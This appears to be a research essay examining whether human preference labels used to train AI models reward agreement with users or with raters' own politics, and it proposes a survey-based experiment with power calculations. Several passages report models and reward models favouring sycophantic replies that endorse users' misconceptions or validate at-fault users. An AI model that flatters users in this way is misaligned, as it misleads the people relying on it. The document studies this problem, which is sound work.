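Hinterreiter used two measures of accuracy. The F1 score combines the share of a participant's marked words that the researchers also considered biased (76% on average) with the share of all the biased words that the participant found (32% on average). Participants therefore missed many biased words but rarely marked neutral ones. The other measure, d′, compares how often someone marks biased words with how often they mark neutral ones. A person who marked 32% of the biased words and 6% of the neutral ones would have a d′ of about 1.1, close to the average in the study. A cautious person can sometimes raise their F1 score just by marking more words, whereas d′ is meant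 to measure how well someone tells biased words from neutral ones.

Participants also rated how biased each statement was overall. The table shows the estimated change in each group's results, in standard deviations of the measure, when a statement matched the group's politics. Each estimate is a sum of coefficients from Hinterreiter's regressions.

| Measure | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
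|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by F1 | −0.39 | +0.34 | +0.17 |
| Accuracy by d′ | −0.14 | +0.25 | −0.13 |
| Bias reported in the statement | +0.15 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Liberals and conservatives both did slightly worse on their own side's statements when measured by d′, but only liberals did when measured by F1. Hinterreiter suggests that congruence may work differently in the two groups, but the statements could also explain the difference. Left-wing statements were congruent for liberals and right-wing ones for conservatives. If the biased words were harder to find in the left-wing statements, liberals would have done worse on congruent statements and conservatives better, even if politics influenced nobody.

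Averaging the two groups removes most of this problem, for the same reason that balancing prompts across the two sides removes a difference in writing quality. The average drop is 0.11 standard deviations on F1 and about 0.14 on d′. The two measures then give fairly similar results, and both suggest that raters are slightly less accurate on statements from their own side. These averages are rough because each group's congruent statements were compared partly with centrist ones, and Hinterreiter didn't calculate how uncertain the averages are. The study also used only six statements and had relatively few conservatives in its sample.

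The ratings of overall bias don't fit the idea that people are blind to bias on their own side. Whether a statement matched a rater's politics had no general effect on the rating. Compared with moderates, liberals reported more bias when a statement matched their politics, although they were worse at finding the biased words. The paper's regression does not support the claim, in its advice to designers, that people across the political spectrum consistently rate content on their own side as less biased.

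These results can be reconciled because noticing that a text is slanted is a different task from identifying the words that slant it. Hinterreiter suggests that liberals recognised the slant but that familiar phrases sounded natural to them. The accuracy regressions also held the overall rating constant, so they compared people who thought a statement equally biased. Among these people, liberals were worse at locating the bias when they shared the statement's politics.

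The accuracy scores also depend on the researchers' judgment of which words were biased. Their agreement before discussion was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one statement, they judged "curdling" a biased way to describe the economy, but a participant who left the word unmarked may have thought it was fair.

For preference labels, the results on trust may matter more than any of these measures. Participants put more trust in statements that matched their politics, and this match was the strongest predictor of trust. A person can apparently admit that an article is biased and still trust it because it comes from their own side. Choosing the better of two AI answers is a broad judgment, more like deciding whether to trust a statement than searching it for loaded words, so asking raters to check for bias may not stop them from favouring answers that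 match their politics.

Hinterreiter found that practice helped with the narrower task of finding biased words. Participants who had first read nine statements with the biased words highlighted then found 37% of the biased words in new statements without help, compared with 25% for those who had seen no highlights. But political congruence still affected accuracy.

### What models learn from such labels

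Sap and colleagues looked for signs of raters' beliefs in Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they called the analysis a pilot. It also can't show where the resemblance came from, because they compared the system with their own participants, not with the people whose labels had trained it.

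The way a company combines labels can strengthen a shared preference before training begins. Suppose 70% of raters would favour an answer because it matches their views. If three raters judge the answer and the company keeps only the majority verdict, the answer wins about 78% of the time. In Ali and colleagues' data, training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, even though this also left only one score per answer, so the advantage came mainly from keeping information about disagreement rather than from having more training examples.

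*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) examined the opinions of the models themselves. It introduced a collection of questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with respondents' answers and demographic details. According to Zhao, Xiao and colleagues in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), the study found that models' default opinions were closer to those of some American groups than others, and that training after the initial text-learning stage moved them further towards left-leaning opinions.

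We would expect this lean if most raters were liberal and favoured answers they agreed with. But companies also choose the prompts, write the raters' instructions and decide what a model should refuse to say, and any of these could have the same effect. The models from that time are also several generations old. The finding is a reason to investigate raters' opinions, but it is weak evidence that those opinions caused the lean.

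Zhao and colleagues used the same survey questions to test what models learn when labels always favour one group's opinions. A language model rewrote each question as a neutral request and wrote replies arguing for the different options. For Democrats, the researchers labelled the reply arguing for the most common Democratic answer as better than a reply arguing for any other option. They did the same for Republicans, using the same questions, and trained models on 28,170 pairs for each party.

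No person rated these replies. The labels are those a rater would give if they always picked the answer that matched their party's usual opinion. The requests stated no opinion, so the labels contain no agreement premium.

The researchers trained four small models in this way and tested them on 265 questions not used in training. They also trained models for groups defined by gender, education, income and marital status. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, DPO-trained models favoured their own group's answer 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29%. The gap was widest for political groups. The models had therefore learned something about a party's outlook that carried over to new questions.

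The Democratic models started with a closer match to their party's opinions and improved more than the Republican ones, so the difference between them roughly doubled. Zhao and colleagues think models' existing left-leaning opinions may make it harder to train them to lean right, but they didn't test this.

Real ratings would probably have a weaker effect. The researchers treated each party's most common answer as if every member held it, and they never rated a reply higher for being clearer or better informed. Human raters disagree within their own party and also care about qualities like these. In Ali and colleagues' study, agreement on toxicity was low within both the liberal and conservative groups.

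Zhao and colleagues then tested whether training on a party's opinions had made the models more or less sycophantic. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and removed those that made the writer's politics or other characteristics easy to guess. The Democratic models affirmed the writers more than the original models did, and the Republican models affirmed them less. The decrease appeared in all four models and the increase in three.

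The training data contained no user opinions to flatter, so this result does not show that Democrats' labels reward flattery, though a company that saw only the result might conclude that they do. For the posts with the largest differences, the researchers found that the most similar training examples came from survey questions on which the parties had taken opposite sides, and each model argued for its own party's side. The Democratic models also judged the posts' writers more critically while treating them more warmly, which does not look like greater deference. Zhao and colleagues think the models may have applied an opinion from the training data to a new situation.

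When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question in advance, the groups' losses of accuracy differed by no more than chance would produce. But when a user challenged an answer that the model had already given, all four Democratic models abandoned fewer correct answers than the original models had, while the Republican models did not improve. Training on Democratic opinions therefore tended to make models more affirming in personal conflicts but firmer about correct answers, so it did not increase sycophancy in general.

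## Existing preference datasets, where the rater's view on the issue is unknown

Annotation studies usually record something about raters' politics. But the claim that human feedback makes AI models sycophantic rests largely on big preference datasets that don't record what the rater thought about the issue. Researchers have found that raters in these datasets tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Whether the raters also agreed with the user depends on who wrote the prompts and why, which varies by dataset.

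### The regression behind the claim

The claim goes back to Sharma and colleagues, whose comparison of answers on 23 features used 15,000 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4's verdict on each feature became a number: 1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred:

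P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₂₃x₂₃))

Here each x is the comparison on one feature and each a is that feature's weight. The regression was Bayesian, meaning it started with an assumption about the weights (here, that most were close to zero) and adjusted them to fit the data. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset was correct about 72% of the time.

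No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer with a 6-point advantage would win 56 times in 100 against an otherwise equal answer, a win–loss margin of 12 points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted preferences better.

The agreement feature, which combines explicit and implicit agreement, covers the user's preferences and biases as well as their beliefs. If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a lentil stew recipe matches their preferences better than a beef stew recipe, but it is also just the more helpful answer. Cases like this probably account for some of the measured effect.

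The feature for agreement with the user doesn't account for the crowdworker's own beliefs. Sharma and colleagues did check whether an omitted factor might explain their results, by removing one feature at a time and re-estimating the other weights. Agreement with the user remained one of the best predictors. This is good evidence that the result isn't due to an omitted factor similar to measured features such as friendliness. It is much weaker evidence against the crowdworker's own view as the explanation, because removing friendliness doesn't show the effect of omitting a factor so closely tied to agreement with the user.

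The effect on trained models was mixed. Anthropic had used some of the same data to train the reward model for Claude 2. When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, two kinds became more common. The reward model also scored replies that endorsed a user's misconception higher than corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time, but each endorsing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored the correction higher.

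### Who wrote the prompts and who judged the answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper for the HH-RLHF dataset, reports that crowdworkers wrote the requests themselves and chose between two replies at each turn of the conversation. The detailed instructions told them to ask whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead describe the crowdworkers as choosing the more helpful response "as if they had written the requests".

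The opinion overlap would therefore have been 100% if the workers had always been sincere, but they probably weren't. At one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which of them to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and generally discouraged repetition. The helpfulness data eventually reached 118,000 comparisons, about four per conversation. If the same 20 people had kept producing 80% of it, each would have held about 1,200 conversations. Few people have that many things they want to discuss with a chatbot, so workers must have made up some of their questions, and perhaps some of their opinions.

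The labels are also weak evidence about raters in general, because an opinion shared by most of the 20 workers could influence thousands of labels. Anthropic sent workers a demographics survey, but the responses were anonymous, so researchers can't use them to tell which worker held which opinion.

Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations and compare the same replies. A reviewer had not written the message and might not have shared the writer's opinion. If writers preferred replies that agreed with them more often than reviewers did, that would suggest that being the user, holding the user's opinion, or both affected the choice. Anthropic used the reviews to check the quality of the work and did not report this comparison. It did find that writers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores from reviewers. It attributed this to the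 choice between replies getting harder as conversations become more sophisticated, but differences of opinion could also have contributed.

The overlap should also be high on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, except when they are only testing the models.

Community Alignment is a newer dataset from Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that its annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. These characteristics only roughly predict an annotator's view on a particular issue. Since annotators did not write all the opening prompts, the overlap was probably lower than in the other two datasets, but nobody measured it.

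| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers | Two, from the same model or different ones |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | Two, usually from different models |
| Community Alignment | Partly the annotators, partly others | Annotators in five countries | Four, generated to represent diverse values |

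### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used these three datasets to test whether raters prefer agreement in general or mainly when the user is right. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, about 42,000 in all. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did the grading. It first labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then placed each reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability:

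0. strongly challenges the claim
1. softly challenges it
2. asks clarifying questions
3. is neutral
4. leaves out relevant concerns
5. implicitly validates the claim
6. explicitly validates it

The main measure is the more agreeable reply's win–loss margin. For Community Alignment, the researchers compared the chosen reply with each of the three others. The table's last column leaves out pairs in which the replies were equally agreeable.

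| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable reply preferred, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps modest and conclude that they weaken the simple account that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. But the gaps are small partly because many pairs were ties, in which both replies were equally agreeable and raters couldn't show a preference for agreement. When one reply was more agreeable, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it 59% of the time. The apparent difference between these two datasets comes almost entirely from ties.

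Whether HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena had the larger margin also depends on the grader. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Chatbot Arena's margin was larger, at 10.2 points to 7.1, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro both were 9.2. Community Alignment had the smallest margin with all three graders. On the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs that all three had graded, any two graders gave the same verdict (that one reply was more agreeable, or that the two were equal) only 54 to 61% of the time. If the graders' errors were random, the true margins are probably larger than the measured ones.

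Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that an earlier analysis, *ELEPHANT* (2026) by Cheng and colleagues, also found a small effect. It examined four preference datasets for social sycophancy, which means excessive validation of how users want to see themselves. In all four, preferred replies were socially sycophantic slightly more often than rejected ones. This analysis also measured whether replies suited the user, so it can't show whether they suited the rater.

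Bhattacharjee and colleagues next divided the examples by the validity and subject of the claim. The table gives the margins, with ties included.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
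| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The researchers stress that positive margins are common where agreement is appropriate, as with valid claims. A preference for accuracy could explain those margins, but it can't easily explain the ones for contested moral claims, which have no agreed right answer. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the margins for contested moral claims are at least as large as those for valid factual claims. An agreement premium, a congruence effect or better writing in the agreeable replies could each be responsible.

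The most striking difference is for invalid moral claims, where Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points and Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each group has more than 100 comparisons. If each had 100, half of them tied, the standard error would be about 7 points for each margin and about 10 for the difference between them. The 25.7-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could be quite different.

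The label "invalid moral claim" is also imprecise. The researchers gave each conversation the worst validity label of any claim in it, and a conversation could count under several subjects. Someone who misstated a fact while complaining about their sister could therefore appear in this group even if their moral judgment was sound.

Using a stricter measure, Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted replies that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Preferred replies failed in this way more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred replies were also less likely to push back wrongly, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. In Chatbot Arena, the preference against undeserved criticism was about twice as large as the preference for undeserved agreement.

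Raters also tended to prefer agreement more when the user seemed closed to other opinions. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreement was 21.8 points when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. A congruence effect would produce this pattern, since people who sound certain in their prompts probably hold strong opinions when they vote. But the pattern would also appear if people who want reassurance enjoy getting it, which is an agreement premium.

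### Could opinion overlap explain the different margins?

In the formula from the second section, the measured margin is s + (2p − 1)c, where s is the agreement premium, c is the congruence effect and p is the opinion overlap. Suppose s and c were the same in all three datasets and only p differed. Suppose also that every HH-RLHF worker and Chatbot Arena voter was sincere, so that p was 100% in both.

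It is better to leave out ties here, because the formula concerns pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other does not. Without ties, the margins are about 17.7 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and about 5 points for Community Alignment. So s + c is about 17.7 points, and the other two values depend on the unknown overlap in Community Alignment.

| Assumed overlap in Community Alignment | Congruence effect (c) | Agreement premium (s) |
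|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.5 points | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 12.7 points | 5.0 points |
| 75% | 25.4 points | −7.7 points |

All three rows fit the margins exactly. In the first, the two effects are about equally large. In the last, raters strongly prefer answers that match their own opinions and dislike answers that agree with the user. The margins would fit just as well with no congruence effect and an agreement premium of 17.7 points in two datasets and 5 in the third. The table therefore shows only that overlap could explain the difference.

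Comparing different kinds of claims offers a slightly better test. Most raters probably believe a valid claim even if someone else wrote the prompt, so the overlap for valid claims should be high in every dataset. The person who wrote an invalid claim may believe it, but other raters often won't, so differences in overlap should matter most for invalid claims. The margins for Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fit this prediction, differing by 10.1 points for valid factual claims and 25.7 for invalid moral ones.

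HH-RLHF doesn't fit this explanation, because its workers also wrote their own prompts, yet their margin for invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points, much closer to Community Alignment's than to Chatbot Arena's. Perhaps the workers didn't believe the bad moral claims they wrote, which would mean the overlap was low. But nobody measured the overlap, and almost any result could be explained by assuming it was higher or lower.

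### Rival explanations

The datasets differ in the kinds of claims users made. Users made claims about themselves in 37% of the Community Alignment conversations that the researchers graded, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Moral claims were also more common in Community Alignment, and factual claims were less common. These differences can't fully explain Community Alignment's smaller margin, because its margin was the smallest for all seven kinds of claim in the table. Claims of the same kind could still differ between datasets, since an invalid moral claim might be a mild complaint about a colleague in one and a plan for revenge in another.

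The HH-RLHF instructions told workers not to reward false statements and said that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour. A worker who followed them would often choose the reply that challenged a bad moral claim, even if they had made the claim themselves. This could explain the dataset's 3.4-point margin without any difference in overlap.

The instructions may also have increased the overall HH-RLHF margin for reasons unrelated to opinions. They discouraged irrelevant questions, such as asking for more detail about the pets when a user wants to know how to introduce a new dog to a cat. On the agreeability scale, a reply that asks a question scores 2 and a neutral reply scores 3, so a worker who chose the neutral reply because it got to the point would have counted as preferring agreement.

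Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the plausible but untested suggestion that how people see their role may matter too. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whichever reply they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values.

The raters also differ. HH-RLHF relied heavily on a few American crowdworkers, whereas Community Alignment had balanced samples from five countries. Language doesn't seem to explain the different margins, because Community Alignment's margin was only 0.7 points in its English conversations. Among its American annotators, the margin for contested moral claims was 5.0 points, but this came from 342 comparisons and has a standard error of almost 4 points. For valid factual claims it was 3.4 points, with 80% of pairs tied. In the remaining pairs, the Americans chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, the same as HH-RLHF and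 Chatbot Arena raters did across all claims. That figure also has a standard error of about 4 points, but it suggests that, because of the ties, the margin understates any preference these annotators have.

The pairs of answers also differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena usually compares different models, so if the better models are also more agreeable, some of the margin comes from their quality. The HH-RLHF dataset leaves out comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. This would increase its margin if workers felt more strongly about replies that differed in how much they agreed.

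An agreeability score may miss how Community Alignment's answers differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply mentions the comfort of faith and another says that healing takes time. Both support the user, so they could get the same score, but a religious annotator may well prefer the first and an atheist the second. A dataset can therefore have almost no agreement margin even if its raters strongly favour answers that match their own views.

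Older datasets may contain fewer choices of this kind. The same researchers gave 21 models everyday prompts and sampled four answers at a time in the usual way. On average, only 15% of these sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers representing diverse values raised the figure to 60%. If the answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena were as uniform as those sampled in the usual way, religious raters seldom saw one that reflected their outlook, so their labels can't show how much they would have preferred it.

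In a related survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, respondents varied widely in the values they preferred in AI answers. But the researchers inferred each person's values from the answers that person chose, so the survey can't show whether people chose answers that matched values they already held.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend representative groups of raters and more diverse answers, because these may better capture preferences against inappropriate validation. Community Alignment has both features, and three of the researchers also helped to create it. The recommendation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show whether either feature made a difference, because the datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and opinion overlap.

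A comparison within Community Alignment would avoid some of these problems. If people favour their own opinions, the margin should be larger when annotators rate replies to prompts they wrote themselves than when they rate replies to ready-made ones. The annotators, instructions and method of generating answers would be the same, but the topics would differ, and a larger margin could also mean that people enjoy agreement more when it is addressed to them. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of a prompt and its answers, so their choices would show how much raters differ on the same set. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, and some may have written that they picked an answer because they agreed with it. But an explanation written after the choice is poor evidence of what someone believed before reading the answers.

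## Surveying raters first and separating the two effects

Researchers can't recover the raters' views from the datasets in the last section, and nobody chose which opinions the prompts would state. A new experiment could fix both problems by asking raters for their views before they read any answers and randomly assigning the opinions stated in the prompts.

### The design, step by step

Suppose researchers pick 20 disputed questions of value, including whether to abolish the death penalty.

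1. **Survey the raters.** A week before the task, each rater gives a view on every issue and says how strongly they hold it.
2. **Write three prompts per issue.** One states an opinion for abolition, one states an opinion for keeping the penalty, and one asks the question without an opinion.
3. **Write three answers per issue.** One argues for abolition, one argues for keeping the penalty, and one is balanced. The same answers go with all three prompts.
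4. **Assign at random.** On each issue, a rater sees one of the prompts and two of the answers, in random order.
5. **Collect the label.** The rater picks the answer that is more helpful to the person who asked.

This is a factorial design, meaning every version of the prompt appears with every pair of answers. The rater's view is another factor, which the researchers measure but can't assign.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested models with paired prompts like these. On each of 25 topics, the user stated one position in one prompt and the opposite position in another. Some topics, such as the shape of the Earth, had a settled scientific answer, and on those the first position was always false. Agreeing with it therefore always meant being wrong, which is a good reason to choose questions of value.

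Step 3 is the hardest. The two one-sided answers should have the same tone and equal numbers of words, factual claims and sources. A language model can write both from one outline. A separate group of people can then check the match, but the group needs equal numbers from each side because their scores will contain a congruence effect too. The balanced answer can't match the others in every respect, because at the same length it has room for only about half as much evidence for each side. A rater who prefers a one-sided answer may therefore want more depth, not agreement.

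Reusing the answers prevents a model from writing more fluently when it agrees with the user. It also rules out replies that begin "You're right", which would make no sense after a neutral or opposing prompt. The design therefore measures the reward for taking the user's side but not for praising the user.

The table shows the expected lead, in points, of the answer for abolishing the penalty over the answer for keeping it. It uses the earlier values of 4 for the agreement premium and 10 for the congruence effect.

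| Rater's prior view | Prompt favours abolition | Prompt states no opinion | Prompt favours keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish | +14 | +10 | +6 |
| Keep | −6 | −10 | −14 |

The researchers estimate the agreement premium by comparing the same kind of rater across prompts. When the prompt changes sides, the lead falls by 8 points in both rows, and the premium is half of that, or 4 points. They estimate the congruence effect by comparing the two kinds of rater on the same prompt. The gap is 20 points in every column, and the effect is half of that, or 10 points. If the abolition answer were better written, all six numbers would rise by the same amount and neither estimate would change.

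The middle column shows whether the premium depends on the rater's own view. If it doesn't, adding an opinion to the prompt moves the lead equally far in either direction, and that is what happens here.

Pairs that include the balanced answer help distinguish a reward for agreement from a penalty for contradiction. If the answer on the rater's own side barely beats the balanced answer, and the balanced answer easily beats the one on the other side, most of the congruence effect comes from dislike of being contradicted. Stray and colleagues' approval ratings had this pattern.

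Every rater in this design judges a stranger's question. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes a more natural setup, in which participants discussed three matters of opinion with an AI persona for up to seven turns each. But the persona supported or challenged the participant's own opinion, so the two effects can't be separated. Researchers could add a group like this to the factorial design. If strangers who shared the user's opinion preferred the agreeing answer by 14 points and users preferred it by 20, being the user would account for up to 6 points. Some of that difference might instead come from the topic and wording of users' own messages.

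### What to ask, and when

The survey should ask about the issue itself. For example, raters could respond to "My country should abolish the death penalty" on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with a separate option for having no opinion. Party is worth one extra question, so that researchers can check how often it would have wrongly predicted a rater's opinion. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) measured both, with a seven-point scale for party and a four-point question on each issue, such as how effective participants thought COVID-19 vaccines were. However, an even number of options pushes undecided people to one side.

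Asking several questions per issue measures a rater's opinion more reliably than asking one. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants answered three questions about their assigned issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, before they saw the AI's arguments. If one question has a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means no random error, a standard formula gives 0.82 for the average of three similar questions.

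Strength of belief matters because, in the Everyday Belief Bias Task, the gap between ratings of the two sides widened as beliefs grew stronger. A survey that recorded only direction would group a lifelong campaigner against executions with someone who leans slightly against them.

Asking raters for their opinions before an experiment can prime them to think about those opinions, while asking afterwards lets the experiment change the opinions they report. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off mathematically. The order made no apparent difference in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiment. Sheagley and Clifford, cited by Blackwell and colleagues, got similar results whether they asked just before an experiment or in an earlier survey. But Blackwell and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions,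 asking beforehand can't show anything for certain about how an effect differs between groups, because the question could in principle have changed everyone's response. It is reasonable to assume little or no priming, but the design can't guarantee it.

Larger experiments suggest that the problem is usually small. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) found that asking for people's opinions both before and after an experiment gave much the same results as asking only afterwards. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this on 13,163 Americans and found that asking beforehand made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend it for most purposes because it makes estimates much more precise, even when the two questions are close together. But these experiments asked for the same opinion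 twice, whereas a rater gives an opinion and then judges an answer. A wish to be consistent might shrink the effect when people repeat an opinion but enlarge it when they judge an answer.

Surveying raters a week before the task and including filler questions on issues that never come up in it should make the purpose less obvious. The delay doesn't rule out priming, since some priming effects last for weeks. Researchers could also survey half the raters a week early and half just before the task, then compare the two congruence effects. This check is weak, because with 4,900 comparisons it would reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more.

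### Asking whether an answer matches the rater's views

Researchers can also ask raters directly how well each answer fits their views. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. For each of ten political topics, the students read two explanations of a possible government policy, in random order. A model had written one with access to the student's conversations and the other without. Students rated each explanation on a four-point scale from "Very dissimilar to my political views" to "Very similar to my political views".

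The explanations fitted a student's views better only when the model could work out those views from the conversations, and the improvement was roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points. The question is useful because real answers often don't take a clear side. An explanation of a carbon tax might suit a rater who wants action on climate change but dislikes the explanation's emphasis on markets, and the rater can judge the fit better than a researcher with only a survey response.

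But a rater who is asked after reading the text may decide that a well-written answer fits their views because they liked it. This could explain one result in *I understand your perspective* (2026). Annotators read a post from a Reddit debating forum and chose which of two counterarguments was more likely to change the writer's mind. For 37 of the 42 posts in one set, they chose the counterargument they agreed with. They may have favoured their own opinion, or the better argument may have persuaded them.

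The wording can also merge the two effects. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) measures how sycophantic an answer seems partly with the statement "The AI's response aligned with my point of view." If a rater judged a stranger's conversation, an answer could score highly on that statement while contradicting the user. It would be better to ask raters separately whether the answer agrees with the user and whether it agrees with their own view. Both questions would come after the preference label, so that they can't influence the choice, and the replies would be used only to check the pre-survey.

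### The cost of guessing from party

Suppose researchers skip the issue questions and infer raters' views from their party, which is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that raters share the prompt's opinion in 80% of judgments, as they might if the prompts came from existing users. If the true premium is 4 points and the congruence effect is 10 points, an analysis that ignores raters' views will measure a premium of 10 points.

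Adjusting for party hardly helps. The table divides 100 judgments according to what party suggests and what the rater really thinks.

| Party suggests that the rater | Really shares the prompt's opinion | Really opposes it | Agreeing answer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the prompt's opinion | 80 × 0.75 = 60 | 20 × 0.25 = 5 | 4 + (55/65 × 10) = 12.46 |
| Opposes the prompt's opinion | 80 × 0.25 = 20 | 20 × 0.75 = 15 | 4 + (5/35 × 10) = 5.43 |

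Half the sum of the margins, (12.46 + 5.43)/2, is about 8.9 points, more than twice the true premium. Half their difference is about 3.5 points, roughly a third of the true congruence effect. The adjustment fails because most of the raters who seem to oppose the prompt (20 of 35) share its opinion.

Now suppose that the researchers assign the prompt's opinion at random, so that half the prompts a rater sees are on the rater's side.

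| Party suggests that the rater | Really shares the prompt's opinion | Really opposes it | Agreeing answer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the prompt's opinion | 37.5 | 12.5 | 4 + (25/50 × 10) = 9 |
| Opposes the prompt's opinion | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4 − (25/50 × 10) = −1 |

Half the sum is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, the true premium. Half the difference is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, half the true congruence effect. Randomising the prompt therefore keeps the estimate of the premium correct even when the researchers know little about the raters, but a correct estimate of the congruence effect requires accurate information about raters' views.

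If the guess about a rater's view is right a fraction a of the time, the estimated congruence effect shrinks to (2a − 1) times its true size. In Stray and colleagues' data, views on the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide. If guessing from party were right only 55% of the time, a 10-point effect would look like a 1-point effect.

### How many comparisons

The usual standard for sample size is 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. When every comparison is independent and has a winner, the number needed is about

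n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the margin as a fraction. A 4-point premium requires 7.84/0.0016 = 4,900 comparisons, and a 10-point congruence effect requires 7.84/0.01, or about 780. The smaller effect determines the size of the study.

The 4,900 comparisons must all be between the two one-sided answers, on prompts that state an opinion. If researchers divided comparisons equally among the three prompts and the three pairs of answers, only two-ninths would qualify, and the study would need about 22,000 in total. They could reduce that total by using the balanced answer less often.

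With randomised prompts, a one-sided group of raters gives as precise an estimate of the premium as a divided one. But if 80% of the raters favour abolition, the number of comparisons needed to estimate the congruence effect rises from 780 to about 1,230, because so few come from the other side.

Testing whether the premium depends on the rater's own view takes far more data. A study would need about 88,000 comparisons between the one-sided answers, divided equally among the three prompts, to distinguish a premium of 6 points among raters who share the prompt's opinion from a premium of 2 points among the rest.

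These figures are for independent comparisons, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses a standard correction, which multiplies the required number of comparisons by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of labels in a group and ρ is the correlation between labels within the group. If each rater makes 20 comparisons and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the study needs about 9,600 comparisons from 480 people instead of 4,900 from 245. Giving each rater as many prompts on their own side as on the other should lower the correlation for the premium, since a rater's liking for their own side then cancels out.

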